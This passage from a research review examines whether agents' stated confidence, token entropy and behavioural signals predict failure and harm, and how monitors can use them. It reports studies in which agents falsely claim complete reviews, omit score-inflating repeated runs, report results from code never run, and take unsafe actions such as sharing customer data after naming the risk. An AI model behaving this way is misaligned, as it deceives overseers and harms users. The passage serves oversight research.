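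To see which of these had happened, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on successful and failed patches. GPT's predictions fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction lowered confidence without improving the ranking. Gemini's fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Gemini and Claude seem to have separated good patches from bad ones better when looking for bugs, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

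For GPT, a simple statistical correction called Platt scaling reduced calibration error more than the bug-hunting prompt did. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into an estimated probability. It reduced the error on the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviews. But it doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC is still 0.58 and the corrected numbers help little in choosing which patches to check.

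Looking for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. The extra spending may have improved the ranking for Claude and Gemini, but for GPT, an operator with records of past results could have improved calibration almost for free.

### What overconfidence costs

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measure overconfidence and discriminatory power separately. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the true success rate, and discriminatory power is measured by AUROC. In their first experiment, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on each BigCodeBench task before attempting it. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

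Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed at them. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident and no better at ranking, while more capable Claude models improved on both.

A companion post by the same researchers, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), works out what each weakness costs. A model receives offers of work, earns r for each success and loses c for each failure. Let f be the share of tasks it can do, TPR the share of those that it accepts, and FPR the share of the tasks it can't do that it also accepts. The expected profit per offer is

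r · f · TPR − c · (1 − f) · FPR.

If success earns 1, failure loses 1 and the model can do half the tasks, this simplifies to (TPR − FPR)/2. A model that predicted its own successes and failures perfectly would earn 0.5 per offer.

A model that takes its own estimates at face value should accept any task with an estimated chance of success above c/(r + c), which is 0.5 here. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every task under this rule and made zero profit. Someone with records of its results could instead choose the most profitable threshold, which was 0.97. This raised the profit to about 0.1, which means that the model's acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points higher for tasks it could do than for tasks it couldn't.

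Correcting for overconfidence therefore recovered about a fifth of the possible profit. No threshold could recover the rest, because GPT-4.1's estimates did not separate the two groups of tasks well enough. When a model could do nearly all the tasks or hardly any, even the best threshold did no better than chance. That is a concern for routine tool calls, most of which are likely to be right.

In another experiment, the models received nine offers in a row, decided whether to accept each one, and learned the result of each task they attempted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and ended up accepting about half the offers, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them. Sonnet's profit rose even though its AUROC did not. It could already roughly rank the tasks by its chance of success, and being more selective let it benefit from that ranking.

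Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates of success. Those estimates were too high, but they predicted what the models would do. An agent that overestimates its chances is therefore likely to go ahead when it should not.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls, and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each call. Only four of the ten ranked tasks by chance of success significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

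The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident. How the researchers asked may partly explain the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer whose instructions mentioned signs of confusion. But the models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

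### Why the numbers run high

Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on shopping, household and website tasks. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, and GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev attributes this overconfidence to agents having a reason to defend an action they have just committed to, rather than criticise it. The question format may encourage this, since the agent writes its action before its confidence.

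This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident before they attempted anything. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini was more overconfident before the work than after it. The reviewers in those tests also gave high estimates of success for patches they had not written.

Matsnev concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but should not be read as a probability until it is recalibrated. The ranking also needs checking against simple baselines. Matsnev scored each household task by taking the geometric mean of the confidence stated at every step. For GPT-5.1, this gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt, but replacing the stated confidence with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

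The score worked because failed household tasks took longer, and an operator can count steps without asking the agent anything. On the website tasks, where length was a poor guide, AUROC with the real confidence values was only 0.46 to 0.66. (Confidence stated at the last step has done much better in some web research, which the next section discusses.)

Matsnev's main proposal is to ask the agent for two numbers, the usual confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request, which runs from 0 (the user has specified everything) to 1 (critical details are missing). If a user writes "pay the electricity bill" and the folder holds two bills, an agent may be sure how to make a payment but unsure which bill the user means. A single confidence score combines these two things. When uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5, the agent has to ask the user.

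Matsnev removed details from half the shopping and household requests to see whether agents would notice. The second number helped on average, but models differed widely. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%. Such questions are relevant to unauthorised actions as well as mistakes, because an agent that fills in a missing detail makes a choice the user never made.

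Asking agents for more numbers may also make them less likely to succeed. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the two-number version, a drop that could be chance. The drop was larger on the website tasks, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev read cases in which only the two-number version failed and found that the agents discussed at length whether the request was complete, then thought little about what to do.

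### Newer models and the reports they write

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over two years and found only small gains in reliability despite much larger gains in accuracy. The overall reliability score combines the accuracy of agents' stated confidence with their consistency and robustness, so it doesn't show how much more accurate their stated confidence became.

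In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on astronomy and genomics tasks. On average, the agents overestimated their scores. Of three Qwen3.5 models, the smallest overestimated most, and the medium and large ones did so about equally. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model, although it performed slightly worse on the tasks.

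Telling the agents to verify their answers did not reduce the error. Even under the strictest instructions to verify, the agents checked only the format of the answer in about three quarters of runs. Detailed task instructions reduced the error sharply, and so did a tool that scored the agents' work against the correct solution. Few real tasks come with such a tool, but weaker checks, like a set of examples with known answers, might also help.

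Much of the evidence on the newest models concerns the reports they write when they finish a task. When a model reports that the work is complete, that amounts to saying it is very confident that it succeeded, and researchers can compare that report with the record of tool calls.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files short enough to fit in the models' context. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

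Agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and opened every file in only 366 reviews. Even if agents claimed that all 366 were complete, fewer than half of such claims would have been true. Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

Research agents overstate their results too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 try to invent a new method for training models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human-designed one, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods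 were.

This differs from the overconfidence in the earlier experiments. Both models' transcripts contained reasoning that the repeated runs would inflate the scores, but the write-ups did not include it. A better estimate of the chance of success would not fix this omission. A monitor that reads only the agent's report can also miss a problem that is plain in the transcript.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported results from a final version of a program that it had never run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that operators can trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful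 Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain.

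## How the signal changes over a long task

An agent that takes thirty steps produces thirty uncertainty scores, but an operator usually has one decision to make, such as whether to accept the result, and so needs a way to combine the scores. To step in before the agent finishes, the operator must also use the scores so far to predict how the rest of the task will go, which is much harder than judging a finished run.

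### Combining the steps

Suppose two agents each take five steps to pay a bill. Agent A is confident except at the third step, where it chooses the recipient. Agent B is slightly unsure throughout. Higher scores mean more uncertainty:

| | Step scores | Mean | Maximum | Last step | Average of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
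| Agent B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Agent B ranks as riskier by the mean or the last step, while agent A ranks as riskier by the maximum or the tail average (the average of the worst steps). If A chose the wrong recipient, the mean dilutes its one serious doubt by averaging it with four harmless steps, and the last step omits the doubt. But if A went back and checked the recipient at the fourth step, the doubt no longer matters, and the maximum and the tail average give a false alarm.

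The maximum also tends to rise with the length of the task. If each harmless step has an independent 2% chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, a harmless five-step run sets off an alarm about 10% of the time and a fifty-step run about 64%. A tail average is less sensitive to one stray score, but it still counts uncertainty that the agent later resolved.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested these choices on research agents. Five open models answered questions by searching the web and reading pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. Two of the three benchmarks, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, ask for facts that are hard to find, and the third, Humanity's Last Exam, has expert-level questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also recorded token probabilities. The table shows AUROC for predicting a wrong final answer,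 averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Step scores used | Stated confidence | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the last three | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the last five | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the whole run | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Most uncertain step | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Averaging earlier steps into the stated confidence made the ranking steadily worse. On the two web-browsing benchmarks, stated confidence at the last step beat all ten measures of agreement among eight runs, in both models the researchers checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, semantic entropy over the eight answers did better than last-step confidence.

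Entropy was less dependable. The AUROC of average entropy over a run ranged from 0.27 to 0.74 across the 15 combinations. A value below 0.5 means correct runs tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones. The software around a model can also reverse the signal, as in the *AlphaDiana* tests described earlier. Entropy in those tests often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. An operator therefore can't assume that higher entropy means more risk without checking past runs of the same model in the same software.

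### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

Another way to combine the step confidences is to multiply them, which seems natural when every step has to succeed. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. Both steps succeed in 81% of runs if errors are independent, and in 90% if the errors always fall in the same runs. If the errors never fall in the same run, 20% of runs contain an error, so both steps succeed in 80%.

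An agent that states 90% at each step is perfectly calibrated about its steps in all three cases. Its step confidences therefore can't show which case applies. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Here this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The range widens as the task gets longer. For the previous section's ten steps at 95% each, the chance that all succeed is about 60% if errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

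Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated estimates for each step do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task, and they bound the error from multiplying the steps' success rates. The bound depends on how strongly each step's success correlates with the success of all the steps before it. It is of little use for long tasks, because in a typical case with 20 steps, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push it above 1, where it no longer limits the error.

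To measure the dependence in practice, they used ALFWorld, a simulated household with a planner that works out how many steps remain to the goal. They counted a step as correct if it did not move the agent further from the goal. For an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplication underestimated the share of runs without errors because errors clustered in the same runs.

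Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can err in the other direction because overconfidence compounds. In chains of four unrelated questions, a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 per question became 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. The product also has to fall as a run gets longer, so it partly reflects the number of steps.

### Checking confidence along the way

All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is often untrue. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't need the assumption, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At several checkpoints during each run, the agent estimates its chance of completing the whole task. TC-ECE is the expected calibration error of these estimates, pooled across all checkpoints and compared with the final outcomes.

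Pooling can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence at 100 early checkpoints and at 100 late ones. If 90% of the early checkpoints come from runs that succeed, but only 50% of the late ones do, the pooled success rate is 70% and TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent is 20 points too pessimistic early and 20 points too optimistic late. This can easily happen because failing runs often last longer and so supply more of the late checkpoints. Lin and colleagues recommend also reporting the signed gap between stated confidence and success rate at each stage.

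Their experiment compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. Two models answered 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps. Two others did the household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, a positive gap means overconfidence:

| Model and task | Early gap, points | Late gap, points | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
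|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 | +29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 | +61 | significantly higher | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −12 | +42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30 | +83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence was a clearly better predictor than the step number only for Gemini, where the step number carried almost no information because the runs were so short and uniform. Gemini's late gap rests on only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the household tasks, the step number was a much better predictor than stated confidence, because successful agents finished early and failing ones tended to run towards the limit. Matsnev's household agents, described in the previous section, showed the same pattern.

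An AUROC of 0.29 means Llama's stated confidence was usually higher at checkpoints from failing runs than from successful ones. Recalibration cut its TC-ECE from 0.65 to below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every checkpoint the same estimate. The AUROC after recalibration was 0.50.

All four models were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would still have been useful but little time was left. On the household tasks, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and the models' confidence in that step averaged about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake. But only 8–10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded, because the agents had used too many steps undoing it.

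### When confidence starts to predict the outcome

Li and colleagues' research agents took 14 to 32 steps on average, depending on the benchmark, so the researchers could follow the signal over longer runs. They cut off runs of at least 11 steps at various points and tried to predict the final outcome from the steps so far. Halfway through, none of their five signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way, all were still below 0.70. The AUROC for stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the end.

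Combining signals didn't help much. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Flagging every run with a stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged runs failed. Flagging runs at random would have been nearly as accurate, because 62% of all runs failed. At the end, the same threshold caught only 46% of failures, but 95% of the flagged runs failed. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed. The final estimates ranked runs well even though they were far too high on average, with a calibration error of 0.34.

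Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 85% when it found a promising candidate. The early confidence scores concerned searches the agent soon gave up, so they had little bearing on the final answer.

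The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as those announcing a different approach. Agents switched at least once in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Difficulty doesn't explain the change. For one model on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

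Path switching probably isn't the whole explanation. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more and may already have an answer. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where the researchers detected no switch in most runs, although their method missed about a quarter of switches in a check against human labels. A monitor can't use the last switch as a cue anyway, because nobody knows it was the last until the run ends.

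The wording of the question may not explain the weak early signal. The main experiment's prompt asked how likely the next action was to return useful information. When the researchers instead asked one model about the final answer, either as it worked or in a separate call after each step, its confidence still became informative only near the end.

### Retrying afterwards or intervening midway

If early confidence is a weak predictor of the outcome, acting on it should be less useful than acting on final confidence. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. One checks confidence at every step and makes the agent stop and rethink its plan when confidence drops below 80%. The other checks confidence only at the final answer. If it is below 90%, the method tells the agent that its answer was probably wrong and restarts the whole task, for up to ten runs in total.

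Retrying gave higher accuracy than intervening midway for a similar total number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Each further retry raised accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from confidence, because the methods differ in other ways. A fresh start gives an agent a chance to escape a bad line of search, and knowing which answer to doubt may also help. A comparison with random restarts would be useful.

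Retrying also works only if the first attempt does no lasting damage. Searching and reading leave the web unchanged, but an agent can't undo a payment by starting again.

### Why coding agents gave a weaker signal

The final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found when reviewers judged finished software patches. Differences between the tasks may explain the gap, but coding itself doesn't seem to be the reason. Li and colleagues also ran three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and final confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87.

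Confidence halfway through was also more informative there than on research tasks, at 0.66 to 0.78. Commands create and change files, which makes it harder for an agent to switch approaches. Agents switched in only half of the runs, about twice per run on average, compared with more than eight times on BrowseComp. This fits the path-switching explanation, though the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

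Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked separate reviewers, while the agents in the other study had just done the work and could still see its history. However, reviewers who read the history partway through did little better than those who read only the patch. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agents, but for most models the ranking did not improve significantly by the end.

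Kaddour and colleagues' small sample doesn't fully explain the gap either, because even the upper ends of their confidence intervals for GPT and Claude are below the lowest final result on Terminal-Bench.

A more likely explanation is that some failures are easier for the agent to notice. A research agent that has found nobody who fits all the clues has good reason to doubt its answer, and a failed command often prints an error message. A software patch, however, can look sensible and still fail its tests. This is a guess, since the studies used different models as well as different tasks.

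### Adding signs of trouble from behaviour

Agents often sound confident while doing unhelpful things, such as repeating a search that has already failed. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and rate the risk of failure from signs like this. Halfway through the runs, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the second model's ratings reached 0.81 and the agent's confidence reached 0.93. This was a small test with one pair of models, but it suggests that an agent's behaviour predicts failure better than its stated confidence halfway through a run, but not at the end.

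Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built such signs into an uncertainty score for customer-service agents. At each step, the method computes four numbers:

- the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens, leaving out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens
- how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one, in both meaning and wording
- how far the result of a tool call differs in meaning from the call
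- how far the user's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message

The repetition score requires similar wording because an agent that looks up several orders writes messages with similar meanings but different details. The method weights the four numbers and takes the largest as the step's risk. It then combines the average risk of the riskiest steps with the highest single risk, so that a short breakdown still affects the score of a long conversation.

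TRACER had an average AUROC of 0.73 across three models and three kinds of customer service, compared with 0.57 for entropy and 0.51 for the agents' stated confidence. Adding the four numbers instead of taking the largest gave 0.70, so most of the improvement came from the extra information rather than from how TRACER combines it.

Tayebati and colleagues also report early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER's score crossed the alarm threshold in the first fifth of the run for 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks. These figures cover only failed runs. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100%, so they don't show whether TRACER can tell failing runs from successful ones that early.

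A later test by another group found a much smaller benefit. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on the same customer-service benchmark, and TRACER had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for entropy. The models differed from those in the original test, and the group was comparing TRACER with its own method, so it may have had less reason to tune TRACER carefully. The gain of 0.01, compared with 0.16 in the original test, suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model or the settings.

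Their own method, RUPA, represents a run as a graph. It links each step to earlier ones that it repeats, continues or responds to, and passes uncertainty along these links. If a tool returns an error and the agent carries on confidently, RUPA still assigns some of the risk to the later steps. The researchers designed it after examining failed runs, in which the riskiest steps were spread throughout the run and usually involved repetition or a lack of progress. They did not report how common these patterns were in successful runs.

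RUPA's AUROC averaged 0.71 on customer service. It also averaged 0.71 across three benchmarks, including command-line tasks and general research questions, compared with 0.67 for TRACER and 0.64 for entropy. For one model, replacing the links with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, so the structure of the run seems to matter.

RUPA outperformed entropy most clearly among one model's lowest-entropy runs on the general research questions. Entropy could not separate successes from failures in these runs, but RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85, so some confident failures can be detected from the agent's behaviour. RUPA also helped agents choose between possible next actions. On the command-line tasks, picking the action with the lowest RUPA score gave an average success rate of 22% across four models, compared with 16% for picking the lowest-entropy action and 13% for picking at random.

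Researchers can also extract more information from token probabilities without adding measures of behaviour. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which computes 48 features of a run. These include the token probabilities at the first and last steps, how they change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and the number of steps. A simple statistical model, trained on runs with known outcomes, uses these features to estimate the chance of success.

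On three of the benchmarks, the version that selects the most useful features had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the average log-probability at the last step. Calibration improved far more than AUROC. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.69 to 0.03, while AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64.

That calibration didn't always carry over to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC stayed at 0.64 to 0.65, but the calibration error was 0.50. Training on seven benchmarks worked better on an eighth, GAIA, which tests general research and tool use. The calibration error there was 0.12, compared with 0.38 for the last step's log-probability, and AUROC was 0.65 instead of 0.61. A model trained directly on GAIA had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.14, but a better AUROC,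 0.69, with only about five features. For deciding which runs to check, a modest number of labelled runs from the actual task may therefore be more useful than a large collection from other tasks.

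## Whether uncertainty marks harmful actions or only mistakes

Most results so far test whether uncertainty predicts correctness, measured by whether a call matched a reference answer or an agent completed its task. This is a separate question from whether uncertainty predicts harm.

### Four combinations of confidence and harm

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small company. Each of its calls can be confident or uncertain, and harmless or harmful:

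| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | It opens the invoice that the user named. | It pays a forged invoice, exactly as the user asked. |
| Uncertain | It can't tell how to spell a supplier's name, and searches for the wrong spelling. | It can't tell which of two accounts belongs to the supplier, and pays the wrong one. |

An uncertainty signal separates the rows of this table, mistakes from correct calls, but an operator who worries about harm wants to separate the columns, harmful calls from harmless ones. Suppose the risk scores are 0.2 for opening the invoice, 0.1 for paying the forgery, 0.9 for the wrong search and 0.7 for the wrong account. Both mistakes score above both correct calls, so the AUROC for predicting mistakes is 1.0. The AUROC for predicting harm is only 0.25, because the harmful call scores higher in one of the four pairs of a harmful and a harmless call.

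A model can assign high probability to a harmful tool call because token probabilities measure how well each token fits the preceding text, not the effects of executing the call. Paying the account listed on a forged invoice is as obvious a next step as paying the one on a genuine invoice. Asking the agent how likely the payment is to go through doesn't help either, because the payment will succeed even though the invoice is forged. False information can also increase a model's confidence in its next action, as it did in some of the shop tests in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*.

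Uncertainty can still catch harm that comes from a mistake, such as the payment to the wrong account. How much of the total harm that covers depends on how often correct calls do damage:

P(harm) = P(mistake) × P(harm | mistake) + P(no mistake) × P(harm | no mistake).

Suppose 5% of an agent's calls are mistakes, 10% of the mistakes do harm, and 1% of the correct calls do harm. Out of 1,000 calls, 5 are harmful mistakes and 9.5 are correct but harmful. Even a perfect detector of mistakes would miss about two thirds of the harmful calls. If only 0.1% of correct calls did harm, the detector would miss about 16%.

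### The chance of failure and its cost

How much a possible failure matters depends on its cost as well as its probability. *CASEL* (2026) defines the expected harmful loss of a tool call as

r = p × c,

where p is the probability that the call is invalid and c is the consequence if it is. A call with a 1% chance of destroying a $100,000 database has an expected loss of $1,000. A search with a 40% chance of failing, at a cost of $1, has an expected loss of 40 cents. The search is 40 times as likely to fail, but the database call has 2,500 times the expected loss. A monitor that ranked calls by uncertainty alone would flag the search first.

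Token probabilities don't measure what a database is worth, so the cost estimate has to come from another source. A rough figure for each tool may be enough. In this example, the costs differ by a factor of 100,000 and the probabilities by a factor of 40, so an operator who knew only the costs would still rank the two calls correctly. Uncertainty is more useful when the calls have similar costs, such as two payments of about the same size.

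Expected loss also depends on the actual probability, so a good ranking isn't enough. If the chance of destroying the database were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $100 instead of $1,000. An operator may not be able to tell from past calls which figure is right, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 calls. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small company might easily absorb the $1,000 loss and not survive the $100,000 one.

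*CASEL* counts a call as invalid if it conflicts with the task, a policy, the tool's requirements or the state of the environment. A call that breaks a rule is therefore a failure even when it completes the task. A signal that researchers have tested only on wrong answers may be a poor estimate of the probability that a call is invalid.

### Naming a risk and acting anyway

An agent might give a more direct warning by mentioning the danger in its reasoning. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents do this and whether it changes what they do next. They took 157 recorded runs in which a risk arose from ordinary use rather than from an attack, and varied them to make 1,249 scenarios, each ending at a decision that matters for safety. They had 20 models write the next thought and action. Three language models then judged whether the thought recognised the risk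 and whether the action was safe.

In half of the scenarios, the agent had no safe way to do what the user asked. For example, the user wants the computer to shut down at midnight, but a video-editing program is still running and a warning appears that data will be lost. The agent should ask, suggest something else or refuse. The leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of these scenarios and in 5–7% of those where a safe way existed. For smaller open models, the rates were 58–83% and 12–22%, respectively.

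Shang and colleagues graded the agents' reasoning on four levels. The table covers the scenarios with no safe way to fulfil the request:

| Level | What the agent's reasoning contains | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | No recognition of the risk | 64–77% for leading models |
| D1 | A mention of the risky detail, but only as a fact | 75–95% |
| D2 | The detail as a reason for concern | 33–67 points lower than at D1, for leading models |
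| D3 | An explicit statement of the harm that could follow | A further 8–26 points lower, for leading models |

Mentioning the risky detail alone did not make agents safer. An agent that noted the running program but clicked "shut down anyway" was at D1. Agents became much safer when their reasoning treated the detail as a reason to hesitate.

But agents also acted unsafely after recognising the risk at D2 or D3. The last column below divides these cases by all the cases in which the model recognised the risk:

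| Model | Unsafe | Recognised the risk | Recognised it and acted unsafely | Unsafe share once recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 79% | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 77% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 75% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 62% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 52% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 29% | 16% | 55% |

When they recognised the risk, the leading models acted safely far more often than the two open ones. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 had named the risk in its reasoning before about half of its unsafe actions, compared with about a fifth for Qwen3 8B. A monitor that looks for overlooked risks would therefore miss a larger share of Opus's unsafe actions than of Qwen's.

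One pair of scenarios shows that an agent can act unsafely whether or not it voices concern. In the first, a user asks an agent to check a file for sensitive data and then share it with an outside marketing agency. The file contains customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and eight of the nine models shown withheld it. In the second, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and can't be reached. All nine models shared the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after raising European and Californian privacy law in its reasoning. The others described the same data as ordinary marketing contacts, so a monitor would have found little or no doubt in their reasoning. The judges marked all nine actions unsafe, though some people might consider the user's approval sufficient.

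Removing human oversight turned 45 of 86 previously safe responses (52%) unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected turned 14 of 78 (18%) unsafe. In about 22% of these unsafe responses, the agent had named the risk first.

The levels are less reliable than the safety labels. Human annotators agreed on the level 64% of the time and on whether an action was safe 89% of the time. Part of the link between recognition and safety may also be reverse causation, since an agent that is going to refuse has a reason to write about the risk. Writing the reasoning down seems to help a little. When Shang and colleagues had four models give only an action, the rate of unsafe actions rose by 1 to 11 points.

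None of these labels measures uncertainty. An agent can be certain both that an action is dangerous and that it will take that action, and AURA-Eval doesn't show how sure the agents were.

### Identifying a risk without avoiding it

The same gap appears when researchers ask agents about a danger directly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model plays the part of the tools. They collected 328 runs that contained a risky action and turned each into three tests for nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1:

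| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Read a short description of the situation and say whether the action is risky | Over 98% | |
| Identification | Read the full run and say whether it is risky | 78.2% | 60–88% |
| Execution | Continue the run from just before the risky action, without doing anything risky | 13.3% | 5–26% |

In one scenario, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. A model could nearly always identify this as risky when it read a summary, but it usually did something risky itself when put in the agent's place.

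The tests probably exaggerate the 65-point gap between identification and execution. Every run contained a risky action, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two tests. Tang and colleagues also chose these runs because agents had behaved riskily in them, which made failures on the third test more likely. An agent passed the third test only with the top score on a scale from 0 to 3, so even a minor risk counted as a failure.

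The gap is hard to dismiss entirely, though, because models did much better when prompted to consider safety. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18% to 55%. Having the same model review each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation, raised it to 80%. The model could evidently identify many of the risks but did not do so unprompted while working on the task.

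This suggests asking a model whether a call is dangerous. Most research on stated confidence instead asks whether the call will succeed, which measures expected correctness rather than harm. Tang and colleagues asked about danger but collected yes-or-no answers rather than confidence scores, so their results don't show whether the agents were unsure when they acted. The results also don't show how often a model would wrongly flag a safe call.

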